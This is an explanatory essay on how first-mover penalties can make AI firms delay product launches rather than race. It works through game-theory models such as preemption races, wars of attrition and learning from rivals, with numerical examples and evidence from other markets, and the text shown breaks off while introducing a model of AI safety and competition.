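# When first-mover penalties slow frontier deployment instead of racing

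## What is a first-mover penalty?

A first-mover penalty is a burden that falls on the first firm to launch a product and that later firms avoid at least in part. The first firm may have to teach customers what the product is for, or take the public blame when it goes wrong. If the penalty is large enough, each firm has a reason to let a rival go first.

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, but kept it private, partly out of concern for the company's reputation, as TheWrap reported in *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. This is puzzling because most accounts of competition in artificial intelligence (AI) predict a race.

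*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual view, that the first company to reach a key capability gains market share, talent, data and the power to set industry standards, so every company feels pressure to put speed ahead of testing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) surveys the formal models behind this view, in which a first-mover advantage can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even when it makes harm more likely. The paper also reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development, but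 they were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so. The researchers fixed the competitive structure in advance, so the experiment shows how people behave once they are in a race but not whether AI firms are in one.

### Leader and follower payoffs

Launch, or deployment, means making a product available to users outside the firm. A company can build a system and use it internally for months without launching it, so the order in which firms launch may differ from the order in which they invent. A first-mover advantage is a gain that a firm gets because it launched first, such as users, data or market share. The same launch can bring both an advantage and a penalty. For example, a company might win millions of users and also be the first to be sued.

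A firm deciding when to launch compares two expected payoffs. The leader payoff, V1, is what it expects to earn if it launches first, and the follower payoff, V2, is what it expects to earn if it launches after a rival. Both include losses such as fines and damage to reputation. When V1 exceeds V2, each firm tries to launch before the other, which economists call a preemption race. When V2 exceeds V1, each prefers to let the other go first, so both hold back in a waiting game. A first-mover penalty lowers V1 relative to V2, but a modest penalty on top of a large first-mover advantage still leaves a race.

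In economics, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two firms both plan to launch in June, and launching first is worth 10 while launching second is worth 6. Each could gain by moving its launch to May, so the plan is not an equilibrium, and the same reasoning rules out a plan for both to launch in May. If launching second is instead worth 10 and launching first only 6, a firm that expects its rival to launch in June does better by launching later. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. In a race to the bottom, firms launch early even though they, or society, would do better if all of them waited.

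*Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) gives the example of two coffee shops in one town that run the same franchise and compete away each other's profits. Either can pay to refit and switch to a different franchise, which would give each shop a market to itself. Both would gain, but the shop that stays put would gain without paying for a refit, so each may wait for the other to switch. If the new franchise becomes much more profitable than the old one, but still cannot support two shops, both hurry to switch. Profits in the model change randomly, so the same two shops can wait a long time and then race to switch.

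### Four reasons for delay

A firm may hold a product back for four different reasons, and not all of them involve waiting for someone else. In each case, an outsider sees only that nobody can buy the product.

A first mover's product may not be ready, or it may work but depend on something that does not. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), cite research by Adner and Kapoor on the machines that print circuits onto semiconductors. Firms that pioneered a new generation of these machines did badly when other companies had not yet solved problems with the masks and chemicals the machines needed.

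Alternatively, the firm may judge the risk too high whatever its rivals do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe responsible development as including a willingness to delay release until the developer has established that a system is safe for the public. A company that holds to that standard would do so even if it had no competitors.

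A firm may also be waiting for a rival to go first so that it can learn from the rival's experience or let the rival bear the initial harm.

The firms may instead have agreed to wait. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading AI developers coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. An agreement to delay launches would be a stronger form of coordination.

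Of these, only waiting for a rival is a response to a first-mover penalty. An agreement not to go first may even be a sign of a first-mover advantage, since firms that all preferred to go second would have little need for one.

Observers can better distinguish between a firm's possible reasons for delay once a rival launches. A firm that was waiting for a rival to go first should move soon after the rival launches safely, and pull back if the rival fails.

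| Reason for delay | After a rival launches safely | After a rival's launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| The product is not ready | Launches when its own engineering is done | Little change |
| The firm judges the risk too high whatever rivals do | Stays out | Stays out |
| The firm is waiting for a rival to go first | Launches soon | Pulls back |
| The firms have agreed to wait | If a member broke the agreement, the others probably follow | The remaining firms have more reason to keep to it |

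If a firm launches soon after a rival's safe launch, the timing alone is weak evidence that it was waiting for the rival to go first. A firm that was racing and lost will also launch quickly, to limit the damage. Speed suggests waiting only if the firm already had a finished product that it was holding back. A firm's response to a rival's failure is better evidence, because a racing firm will often treat the failure as an opportunity. Even then, a cautious firm that judges risk for itself may revise its judgement after watching a rival, and it would be hard to distinguish from a firm that had been waiting all along by launch dates alone. What managers wrote or said before the rival launched can sometimes show which kind of firm it was.

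### The assumption behind the race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI at the time, made one of the standard arguments that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. Careful development hurts a company most when being first is valuable, and they acknowledge that their assumption of a first-mover advantage in AI "may not be true". A later entrant can free-ride on the front-runner's research, knows more about the market, faces clearer regulation and may have assets that are easier to redeploy. If the first-mover advantage is weak or absent, companies gain less from speed and a race to the bottom becomes less likely. They present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and do not predict that those scenarios will occur.

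The size of that advantage is still a research question. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for determining when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, would bring lasting economic dominance rather than only temporary gains. However, a firm with the most capable system could still prefer that another firm launch first.

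### What happened to pioneers in other markets

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that a firm should be first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 review of the research popularised the phrase "first-mover advantage" and asked for proof that such an advantage existed. They argued that it depends on particular mechanisms: a technology that rivals cannot easily copy, early control of scarce assets, or the costs to buyers of switching sellers. A decade later they added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. A pioneer with none of these has little protection against rivals.

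Followers have advantages too, and Lieberman and Montgomery think these are often stronger than the pioneer's. The pioneer spends money educating buyers and finding out which designs work, and followers use the results. They cite research by Mansfield, which found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost and that rivals had duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years.

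The statistics nevertheless seemed to favour pioneers. In studies using PIMS, a large database of business performance, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half led their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, identified two serious faults in data of this kind. The database contained only survivors, so the average left out failed pioneers, which should have counted as zeros. It also relied on a single informant in each business to say whether the business had been a pioneer, and 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. When the real pioneer is long gone, people at a successful latecomer can easily come to believe that their firm was first.

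Golder and Tellis used books and articles from each market's early years to identify the first firm to sell a product in it. Across 36 product categories, 47% of these pioneers had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand had ended. Their mean market share was 10%, and only 11% still led the market. Counting only survivors raises the mean share to 19%, so survivor bias explains roughly half of the gap between 10% and the earlier figures of around 30%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to earlier studies misidentifying the pioneers. One study, for instance, treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had entered the market 14 years earlier. They later extended the work to 66 markets and reported in a MarketingProfs article that pioneers mostly fail.

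They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these firms had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% had failed, and their mean market share was 28%. This comparison makes late entry look better than it is, because early leaders are by definition firms that had already succeeded, and the figures leave out the many followers that entered and failed.

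Markides and Geroski, in *Colonizers and Consolidators* (2003), reached a similar view from the histories of 20 markets, including cars, television and mobile phones. A new market typically drew many entrants, then one design became standard and most of them disappeared. Early entrants "almost never" went on to dominate. In *The Innovator's Prescription* (2004), they advised large companies to scale up what others had started rather than try to create radically new markets. In their example, disposable diapers, Johnson & Johnson's Chux came first but cost about 9 cents each, more than double the price of a laundry service. Procter & Gamble spent years getting the cost down and launched Pampers nationally at 5.5 cents, after which Johnson & Johnson withdrew Chux.

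The evidence against pioneering is mixed. Much depends on how a researcher defines the market. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis counted Xerox as a follower in copiers, although it had pioneered plain-paper copying. In the studies they review, the effect of pioneering on survival ranges from a large disadvantage to a clear benefit. On profit, Boulding and Christen found that pioneers earned more for their first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Novelty also seems to matter. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University dissertation on industrial goods, found that pioneers survived significantly more often than early followers when the product was an incremental improvement, but not when it was really new. Driverless cars and chatbots look more like the really new kind. In a 2026 interview with UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman said that "on balance, first-movers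 don't do well", though he still thinks that small startups have little choice but to pioneer.

This research measures V1 and V2 only indirectly. V1 and V2 are two possible futures for one firm, but the research mostly compares different firms, such as a startup that went first and a large company that came later. The followers in these histories also won largely through better products, lower prices and wider distribution, and avoiding blame for a public failure played little part. The poor record of pioneers did not make firms wait, either. In the markets Markides and Geroski studied, many firms rushed in early and most later left. Golder and Tellis suspect that expected profit explains the rush, because a small chance of dominating a market can be worth a great deal and even a pioneer that eventually fails has the market to itself for a while. Lieberman and Montgomery point to overconfidence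 among entrepreneurs. Under either explanation, firms can race into a market where followers usually win, and they will wait only if they expect, before anyone has launched, to do better by going second.

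## When does it pay to launch second?

A firm's payoff depends on both who launches first and when. The leader and follower payoffs therefore become V1(t) and V2(t), where t is the date of the first launch. Both assume that the follower then launches at the time that suits it best. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, give the example of Apple and Samsung deciding when to release a new phone. The earlier phone may win loyal customers and a network of related products, which raises V1. The later phone may have better features and cost less to make, which raises V2.

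Money that arrives later is worth less, and the discount rate, r, measures how much less. At 10% a year, a payment of 110 received one year from now is worth about 100 today.

### How a race uses up the gain from being first

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) presents the standard model of a preemption race. Two firms can each adopt a new technology once. Adoption gets cheaper every year, which is a reason to wait, but the first adopter has an advantage over its rival until the rival adopts too. Each firm immediately sees what the other has done.

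*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) plots this model for a numerical example. With the paper's amounts scaled up, a launch costs 100 today and about 8% less each year, and the discount rate is 2%. A firm earns nothing before it launches, 3 a year while it is the only seller, and 1.2 a year once both firms are selling.

At 1.2 a year, launching second does not become worthwhile until about year 26, so whichever firm goes second will wait until then. A firm that was certain of going first would launch in year 15, when the cost has fallen to 30. In today's money, going first in year 15 is worth 36 and going second is worth 28.

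Both firms want the 36, so each moves its launch ahead of the other's planned date, as in the example of the June and May launches. This stops at about year 7, when the cost is still 56 and going first is worth only 28, the same as going second. At any earlier date, a firm would rather follow. So one firm launches in year 7, the other in year 26, and both end up with 28. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, sets out the same steps in general form and adds that identical firms each have an even chance of being the leader.

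The leader would have been 8 better off than the follower, but competition to be first led it to spend all 8 on launching while the technology was still expensive. One firm would gain from a later start and neither would lose. Customers, however, get the product eight years sooner, so the firms' loss is not necessarily a loss to anyone else, unless the early product is also more dangerous.

The result depends on firms being able to react to each other. Hoppe contrasts it with an earlier model by Reinganum, in which both firms commit to a launch date at the outset. In that model, the first firm launches later and keeps its higher payoff, because its rival can no longer preempt it. Hopenhayn and Squintani, in *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), found that firms also wait longer when they cannot see how far their rivals have got.

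Even firms that can react may avoid racing if the gain from going first is small. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that both may then wait and adopt together at a late date. In an example using a second set of numbers from Steg, each firm already earns 0.6 a year from its old technology, loses that income if its rival moves first, and earns 2.2 a year if it is the only one to have moved. Launching together in about year 35 is worth 42 to each firm, and neither deviates because doing so would be worth at most 41. This delay requires neither an agreement nor a first-mover penalty. It is fragile, however, because the same game has another equilibrium in which the firms race in about year 13, which is worth 35 to each.

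There is fairly little evidence that real firms race in this way. Hoppe found few empirical studies that tested the timing models directly. One exception is Genesove's work on American daily newspapers and offset printing presses in the 1960s. Where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press than a newspaper that still had a rival. That fits preemption, but the survivor may also have had less reason to adopt because it had no rival's readers to win.

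### The war of attrition

The standard model of a waiting game, the war of attrition, comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) considered two animals that compete for something, such as a territory, by displaying at each other without fighting. The one that gives up first loses. Displaying takes time and energy, and the winner uses as much as the loser because the contest ends for both at the same moment.

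Suppose animals compete for a prize worth v, and let m be the amount an animal is willing to lose by persisting before it gives up. No fixed value of m is stable. If every animal has the same m, one that persists slightly longer wins every contest. Raising m does not solve the problem, because once m is more than half of v, animals lose more than they gain on average, and one that gives up immediately does better. Persistence is stable only if it is unpredictable. Maynard Smith showed that it must follow an exponential distribution with an average loss of v, so an animal that is still displaying is no nearer to giving up than when it began.

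Two results carry over to firms. The expected gain from the contest is zero, because each animal wins v half the time and spends v/2 on average. An animal also gains nothing by showing how long it means to continue, because an opponent that learns it will soon give up can outlast it. In a study of Siamese fighting fish that Maynard Smith cites, the length of contests varied widely and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end, as the theory predicts.

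*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) gives the general definition of a war of attrition. Each of two players chooses when to concede. The payoff from conceding falls over time, but at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first. In a waiting game over a launch, the player who concedes enters the market, whereas in the conflicts economists first used the model for, such as price wars, the player who concedes leaves it.

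A firm gains V2 − V1 by launching second instead of first, and imitation is one source of that gain. Dasgupta covered both races and waiting games in a 1988 paper on patents, priority and imitation. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) studies what happens when the first firm can license its technology to the other or the other can copy it. *Strategic investment with positive externalities* (Steg and Thijssen, 2023) places that paper among models in which one firm's move benefits its rival, and notes that some of these models still produce a race if the benefit is small. A follower that can copy cheaply has a high V2, but the leader may still earn more from its time alone in the market.

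### How long two equal firms wait

Two identical firms each get a constant payoff V1 from launching first or a larger constant payoff V2 from launching second. Neither earns anything from the product before launching it, and once one launches, the other follows at once. As with the animals, no fixed date is stable if both firms behave alike, so each launches at random at a steady rate h. At a rate of 1 a year, a firm that has not yet launched has about a 1 in 365 chance of launching on any given day. This applies even if neither firm randomizes deliberately, as long as each is unable to predict the other's date, which may depend on test results or internal arguments that outsiders never see.

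A firm will leave its date to chance only if launching now and waiting a little longer are equally good. Over a short time dt, waiting has a cost and a benefit:

- The firm puts off receiving V1, which costs it r·V1·dt.
- The rival launches with probability h·dt, and the firm then gets V2 instead of V1, a gain of V2 − V1.

The two balance when h·(V2 − V1) = r·V1, which gives

h = r·V1 / (V2 − V1).

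With both firms launching at rate h, the first launch arrives at rate 2h. The average wait for an event with that rate is 1/(2h), so

expected delay = (V2 − V1) / (2r·V1).

Suppose r is 0.1 a year, V1 is 100 and V2 is 110. Each firm then loses 10 a year by waiting and gains 10 if its rival launches first. A firm is therefore indifferent between launching and waiting only if its rival launches at a rate of 1 a year. When both firms launch at that rate, the expected delay before the first launch is half a year.

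A first-mover penalty of 20 lowers V1 to 80, leaves V2 at 110, and raises the expected delay to 1.9 years. The delay grows because the penalty raises the reward for following relative to leading, and because firms lose less by postponing a smaller leader payoff. If every firm that launches faces the same penalty, V1 is 80, V2 is 90, and the delay is only 0.6 years. A general risk of lawsuits therefore does little to make firms wait for one another, compared with a risk that falls only on the first firm.

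If V1 is zero or less, nobody launches first, so a product that would be worth 110 to a follower never appears. The delay grows very quickly as V1 approaches zero. The table shows this for a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Penalty | V1 | V2 | Expected delay, two firms | Expected delay, five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 20 on every launch | 80 | 90 | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |
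| 20 on the first firm only | 80 | 110 | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 50 on the first firm only | 50 | 110 | 6.0 years | 9.6 years |
| 100 or more on the first firm only | 0 or less | 110 | Nobody launches | Nobody launches |

These are averages, and the actual wait varies widely. The chance that neither of two firms has launched after a year is about 14% with no penalty and about 59% with a penalty of 20 on the first firm to launch.

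Each firm is indifferent between waiting and launching now, so the game is worth only V1 to each at the start. The cost of delay cancels out the possible gain from earning V2 instead. Firms use up the gain from going second by launching late, just as firms in a race use up the gain from going first by launching early. As a result, a penalty of 20 that only one firm will pay lowers each firm's expected value by 20. The same penalty on every launch lowers their values by the same amount but produces much less delay.

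The calculation so far holds V1 and V2 constant. If they change over time, the launch rate becomes

h(t) = (r·V1(t) − V1′(t)) / (V2(t) − V1(t)),

where V1′(t) is the speed at which the leader payoff is rising. If a product is improving so fast that V1 grows by more than r, the top line is negative and both firms hold back, but a firm with no rivals would do the same. If the product is going out of date, waiting becomes expensive. Suppose both payoffs halve every year. The penalty of 20 that delayed the first launch by 1.9 years now delays it by less than three months. In a field where products age that quickly, a first-mover penalty has to be very large to hold anyone back for long.

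### More rivals, longer waits

With N firms, any one firm's N − 1 rivals must together launch at the rate r·V1/(V2 − V1) to keep it indifferent. All N firms together launch at N/(N − 1) times that rate, so

expected delay = ((N − 1)/N) · (V2 − V1) / (r·V1).

In the example without a penalty, going from two firms to five raises the expected delay from 0.5 to 0.8 years. More competitors mean a longer wait because each firm can leave the first launch to more rivals. However many firms there are, the wait is never more than twice as long as with two.

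Extra firms also share the market, which changes the payoffs. The delay depends only on the ratio of V2 to V1, so it stays the same if crowding shrinks both in proportion. If followers arriving together mainly reduce V2, the delay gets shorter, and if V2 falls below V1, the firms will race.

The formula also assumes that one launch frees all the other firms to follow. That is reasonable if the penalty comes only from being first, such as the cost of a test case in court that settles the law for everyone. If the second firm to launch also expects a penalty, the remaining firms begin a new waiting game after the first launch. Hoppe describes a model by Kapur with a series of these waiting games.

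### Which firm goes first

The game also has equilibria without delay. If firm A is sure that firm B will never go first, A's best choice is to launch today and earn 100. B then follows and earns 110, so it was right to wait. Swapping the two firms gives another equilibrium. In both cases, the firms together earn 210, instead of 200 under random delay. Long waits between equal firms therefore come from uncertainty over which of them will go first.

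Almost any visible difference can remove that uncertainty. Maynard Smith showed that if latecomers to a territory always retreat from the animal already there, no individual gains by doing otherwise, even when latecomers would do just as well in a long contest. The opposite habit, in which the animal already there retreats, would be equally stable. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) likewise found a continuum of unequal equilibria when contestants have private information, even if the only visible difference between them has no effect on their payoffs. An observer therefore often cannot predict from theory alone who will move.

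It is easier to predict which firm will launch first when their payoffs differ. Suppose that B would face a penalty of 20 for going first and A would face none, so that A gets 100 from launching first and 110 from launching second, while B gets 80 and 110. Even if A knew that B would launch in a year, A would prefer to launch today, because 110 in a year is worth slightly less than 100 now. B would wait up to three years for A to launch. Because A knows that B is willing to wait longer, A has good reason to stop waiting. The firm with the least to lose by going first tends to go first. One example is a startup with little reputation to damage. If it is also short of cash, it will be more impatient, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

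This is only a tendency, because an immediate launch by B is still an equilibrium. If both firms choose their launch dates at random, the result reverses, because each firm's launch rate has to keep the other indifferent. A launches at a rate of 0.27 a year and B at a rate of 1, so B, which faces the penalty, goes first about four times in five. That is hard to believe of real companies, and it is a good reason not to apply the random equilibrium to firms that are visibly different.

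Newer work supports the common-sense answer in at least one setting. Schmidt, Streekstra and colleagues (2024) studied election candidates who each do better by announcing a policy after their opponent. There was often a single equilibrium, in which the stronger candidate announces first. The weaker candidate gains more from going second, so has more reason to wait. The stronger candidate therefore has less to lose by going first, but this may not be true of the stronger firm, since a large company can have both the better product and the more valuable reputation.

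Efficiency plays a similar role in races, at least between two firms. *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) starts from an earlier result that the more efficient of two firms enters first, and shows that this order can be reversed with three firms.

### When both forces are present

Most markets offer some reward for going first and some for going second, so a small change can turn a race into a waiting game, or the reverse. Hoppe describes a model in which a product's quality improves for as long as a firm keeps developing it. If development costs nothing, the firms always race, because a temporary monopoly is worth more than a better product later. Above a certain development cost, they play a waiting game instead.

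Smirnov and Wait (2021), in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage*, proved that a race can break out even when following is better than leading at every date, if payoffs rise and fall over time. For example, suppose two toy makers are choosing when to launch before Christmas. For each of them, leading in November is worth 9 and following a November launch is worth 12. But if one firm expects the other to wait until January, when following will be worth only 8, it will lead in November and get 9. The other firm, expecting a November launch, may then prefer to lead in October.

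In a 2020 working paper on the same subject, Smirnov and Wait find that reasoning of this kind can lead a firm to launch at the start. They compare it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking a growing pot of money or leaving it for the other, and strict backward reasoning leads the first player to take it immediately. They relate their results to premature product launches in various markets. A second-mover advantage therefore leads firms to wait only if they also expect that following will still pay by the time a rival moves.

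*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) finds the opposite, a very long delay. In its model, the market's total profit rises and falls unpredictably. The leader has the market to itself until the follower enters, and then they split it equally. The follower pays at most half of the leader's entry cost because it can learn from the leader's mistakes. Each firm's entry rate is the profit it gives up by waiting divided by the entry cost it would save by following. This is the formula for h in a changing market.

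In the main example, the leader's entry cost is 1 and the follower's is 0.5. A firm with no rival would enter once the market's yearly profit reached 0.0485. Two rivals both hold back until it reaches twice that, 0.097, and even then they enter only at random. With profit at 0.1, the chance that either firm enters is 3.57% within a year and 15.4% within four years. Measured while profit is still too low for any firm to enter, rivalry destroys 38.5% of the industry's value, or about 28% if the firms know in advance which of them will lead.

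Dai and colleagues call this delay inefficient, but they count only the value of the two firms, not the effects on customers or anyone the product might harm. By their measure, the best outcome is a permanent monopoly, which saves the second entry cost. The model shows that a waiting game can be very costly to investors, but it does not show whether the public would want the launch sooner.

When the leader's cost is only slightly higher than the follower's, the same market can produce either a race or a waiting game, depending on profit. With costs of 0.6 and 0.5, the firms race to enter when yearly profit is between about 0.022 and 0.041. Above that range they wait, and they begin to enter at random only when profit reaches 0.062. They race at lower profits because the follower would stay out for a while, leaving the leader alone in the market. At higher profits the follower would enter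 immediately, so the leader would pay the higher cost without getting that period alone. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) extends the analysis and confirms that entry can become less likely as demand grows.

The prospect of a race can also shorten a waiting game that comes before it. In Steg and Thijssen's model, the reward for leading and the benefit to the follower vary separately, so firms cannot be sure which will be larger next year. A firm waiting for its rival to move may end up in a race when launching is less profitable. That risk makes waiting less attractive, so the firm may launch while following is still the better role. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, describe markets with the reverse order, where going first is an advantage early on and going second becomes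 one later.

### What the models leave out

In all of these models, a firm launches in a single step that it cannot undo. Real firms often release a product to a few users or in one city, and they can withdraw it. A small release may let a firm gauge the penalty before risking all of it, which would make firms less reluctant to go first.

The simple formula for h also assumes that a firm earns nothing while it waits. An established company often earns income from an older product that the new one would replace. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) models this kind of income. If a firm earns w a year until its own launch, the rate in the simple formula becomes h = (r·V1 − w)/(V2 − V1). With payoffs of 100 and 110, an income of 5 a year doubles the expected delay from half a year to a year, and an income of 10 or more stops either firm from going first. Stańczak and Struski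 add a penalty for moving last, which limits the delay. The example suggests that an established company may be slow to launch mainly because its older product still earns money, even if it also faces a first-mover penalty.

The formula also applies only if each firm knows who its rivals are and what payoffs both it and its rival face. An unexpected entrant can end the wait at any time. Harm to the public affects V1 and V2 only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the firm pay for it, so a firm may be willing to launch first when the public would want it to wait.

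V2 is also fixed in the waiting-game formula, so following is equally attractive no matter how the first launch turns out. But a real follower can watch what happens to the leader and may decide not to launch at all.

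## How does learning from a rival's launch change the choice?

A firm pays to launch its product, but its rivals can see the result and learn from it for free. Whatever they learn about their own products is an information spillover.

Suppose a safe product would earn a firm 1, an unsafe one would cost it 1, and there is a 60% chance that the product is unsafe. Launching today is worth 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 on average. Now suppose a rival's product is so similar that the two are either both safe or both unsafe. A firm that waits for the rival's result will launch only if the rival's product proves safe, so it expects 0.4. By waiting, it avoids an expected loss of 0.6. The first firm to launch therefore faces a first-mover penalty even if courts and customers treat both firms alike, because it takes a risk that the second can avoid.

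*Strategic Management of Operational Resources Under Uncertainty* (Xu, 2016) gives the example of Nucor, a steelmaker that had to decide in the mid-1980s whether to adopt an unproven method of casting thin slabs. Nucor could expect high profits if the method worked, but other steelmakers were bound to notice and follow within a few years.

### Learning from what rivals decide

A firm can learn from a rival's launch before the results come in, because the decision to launch suggests that the rival had grounds for optimism. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) isolates this effect. In the model, some firms have an opportunity to invest, and each firm knows only whether it has one itself. Opportunities are more common when conditions are good, so each investment gives other firms evidence that conditions are good. Firms do not compete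 for customers, and one firm's investment affects the others only through what it reveals.

A simple version of the model in Ohio State University's lecture notes *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"* has two firms. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. A firm has an opportunity to invest 70% of the time in good conditions and 30% of the time in bad ones. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. A firm with an opportunity therefore expects to gain 0.1 by investing now. It would expect to gain 0.24 if it knew that its rival also had an opportunity, and to lose 0.1 if it knew that its rival had none.

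Suppose waiting one period reduces the value of any profit by 10%. In equilibrium, a firm with an opportunity invests immediately with a probability of about 78%, which makes investing and waiting equally attractive. A firm that waits and sees its rival do nothing concludes that the rival probably had no opportunity, and it never invests. When both firms have an opportunity, there is a 5% chance that both wait, take each other's inaction as bad news, and never make a good investment.

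Faster reactions make it more likely that both firms wait and then give up. The chance of this would rise to 9% if waiting barely reduced the value of profit. If waiting reduced that value by more than about 30%, both firms would invest immediately. Chamley and Gale found the same pattern in general. When firms can react very quickly, the game ends quickly and investment may collapse, but this danger disappears if they react slowly enough. Additional firms don't help much, because beyond a certain number they only add to those who delay. In the limit of many firms, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse.

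According to the lecture notes, each firm's expected profit is the same as if it could not see the others, which is still 0.1 in the example. Delay cancels the whole benefit of learning from rivals, just as it canceled the gain from going second in the war of attrition.

### How worse odds can end a race

In Chamley and Gale's model, firms' only reason to hurry is that delay lowers their payoff. *Second-mover advantages in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, 2000) adds learning to Fudenberg and Tirole's model of a race, in which firms also want to be first. In this version, the new technology raises profits only with probability p, and everyone finds out whether it works when the first firm adopts it.

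Hoppe explains in a later survey that the leader pays for the technology whether or not it works, while the follower pays only if it works. A lower chance of success, p, therefore hurts the leader more than the follower. The firms race if p is above a certain value and play a waiting game otherwise.

In Steg's first example of a race, the firms switch from racing to waiting when the chance of success falls to about 70%. If success is certain, going first at the best date is worth 36 and going second is worth 28. With a 90% chance of success, the values are 30 and 25, so the firms still race, and the first launch comes in about year 10. With a 60% chance, the values are 15 and 17, so each firm would prefer the other to go first, and the leader's best date is year 21.

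Hoppe adds that a slightly lower chance of success can make both firms better off. Racing can cost firms more than they gain from being first, so if that chance falls just far enough to end the race, both firms' expected payoffs can jump.

Faster learning makes following more attractive. In the simple war of attrition, this always lengthens the wait, but Xu found that faster learning can also bring the first investment forward. A follower who can learn a great deal by watching the leader a little longer may demand stronger evidence and enter later. When the two compete for the same customers, the leader then has longer alone in the market, which raises its payoff.

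### Drilling for oil next to a rival

Offshore oil provides some of the best field evidence on waiting for a rival's result. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies 2,255 leases off Texas and Louisiana that the US government auctioned between 1954 and 1979. Nobody had drilled in these areas before the sale, so firms bid using seismic surveys. The tracts averaged about 5,000 acres, and neighbouring tracts often shared the same geology. Different firms usually owned them, so one firm's well provided information about another's tract.

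An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the explored tracts produced oil or gas commercially. A firm had five years to begin drilling or lose its lease. A well took about three months, so there was enough time to drill tracts in turn and learn from each result. If firms had coordinated, they would have drilled a first well early and quickly decided about the rest, but if each was waiting for a neighbour to drill, many would still be waiting as the deadline approached.

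Hendricks and Porter estimated how long two firms with neighbouring tracts should wait to drill, in effect using the formula h = r·V1/(V2 − V1). They put the discount rate (r) at 1% a quarter and the value of drilling now (V1) at $3.65 million. Waiting for a neighbour's result would save the cost of a well about half the time, or $0.75 million on average (V2 − V1). Each firm should then drill with a probability (h) of about 5% a quarter, and there is a 15% chance that neither drills until the last quarter of the lease.

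The actual drilling pattern was U-shaped. In areas where the government had sold more than 20 tracts in the same year, firms began drilling on 32% of the tracts in the first year. They drilled 15% of the remaining tracts in the third year and 30% of those still left in the fifth. Across the whole sample, the drilling rate peaked in the final quarter before the deadline. Firms never explored 24% of the tracts, although they had often paid millions of dollars for them.

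Firms drilled their most promising tracts first, so differences in tract quality can explain the first half of this pattern, but not the rush at the end. Hendricks and Porter concluded that firms were acting separately and waiting for one another, except perhaps in the smallest areas. Where the government had sold ten or fewer tracts, drilling ended before the fifth year in about 65% of cases, which suggests that a few neighbours could sometimes coordinate.

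The evidence that firms learned from their neighbours' results is weaker than the evidence that they waited. Firms were more likely to drill where others had drilled since the sale, but the number of successful wells nearby had less effect than Hendricks and Porter expected, and they suggest that firms may have learned of successes late. Firms seemed less likely to delay drilling where a few of them held most of the tracts, as the theory predicts, but this effect was not statistically significant.

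Two features of oil drilling encouraged firms to wait. A firm that found oil did not take customers from its neighbours, so there was little first-mover advantage. Each firm's lease also gave it exclusive rights for five years, so nobody could take its place while it waited. A firm with a new AI product has no such exclusive rights, and a rival that launches first can take its customers.

### Two AI firms choose when to launch

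Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, combined the two forces in one model. The first firm to invest gets a larger market share, the second learns from the first, and the result is either a race or a war of attrition. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, apply a similar idea to AI and add safety testing and legal liability. Their model has two identical firms, two periods and six quantities:

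- λ is the probability that a firm's product is unsafe.
- L is what an unsafe product costs a firm that launches it. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself.
- β is the probability that a firm's own tests detect an unsafe product.
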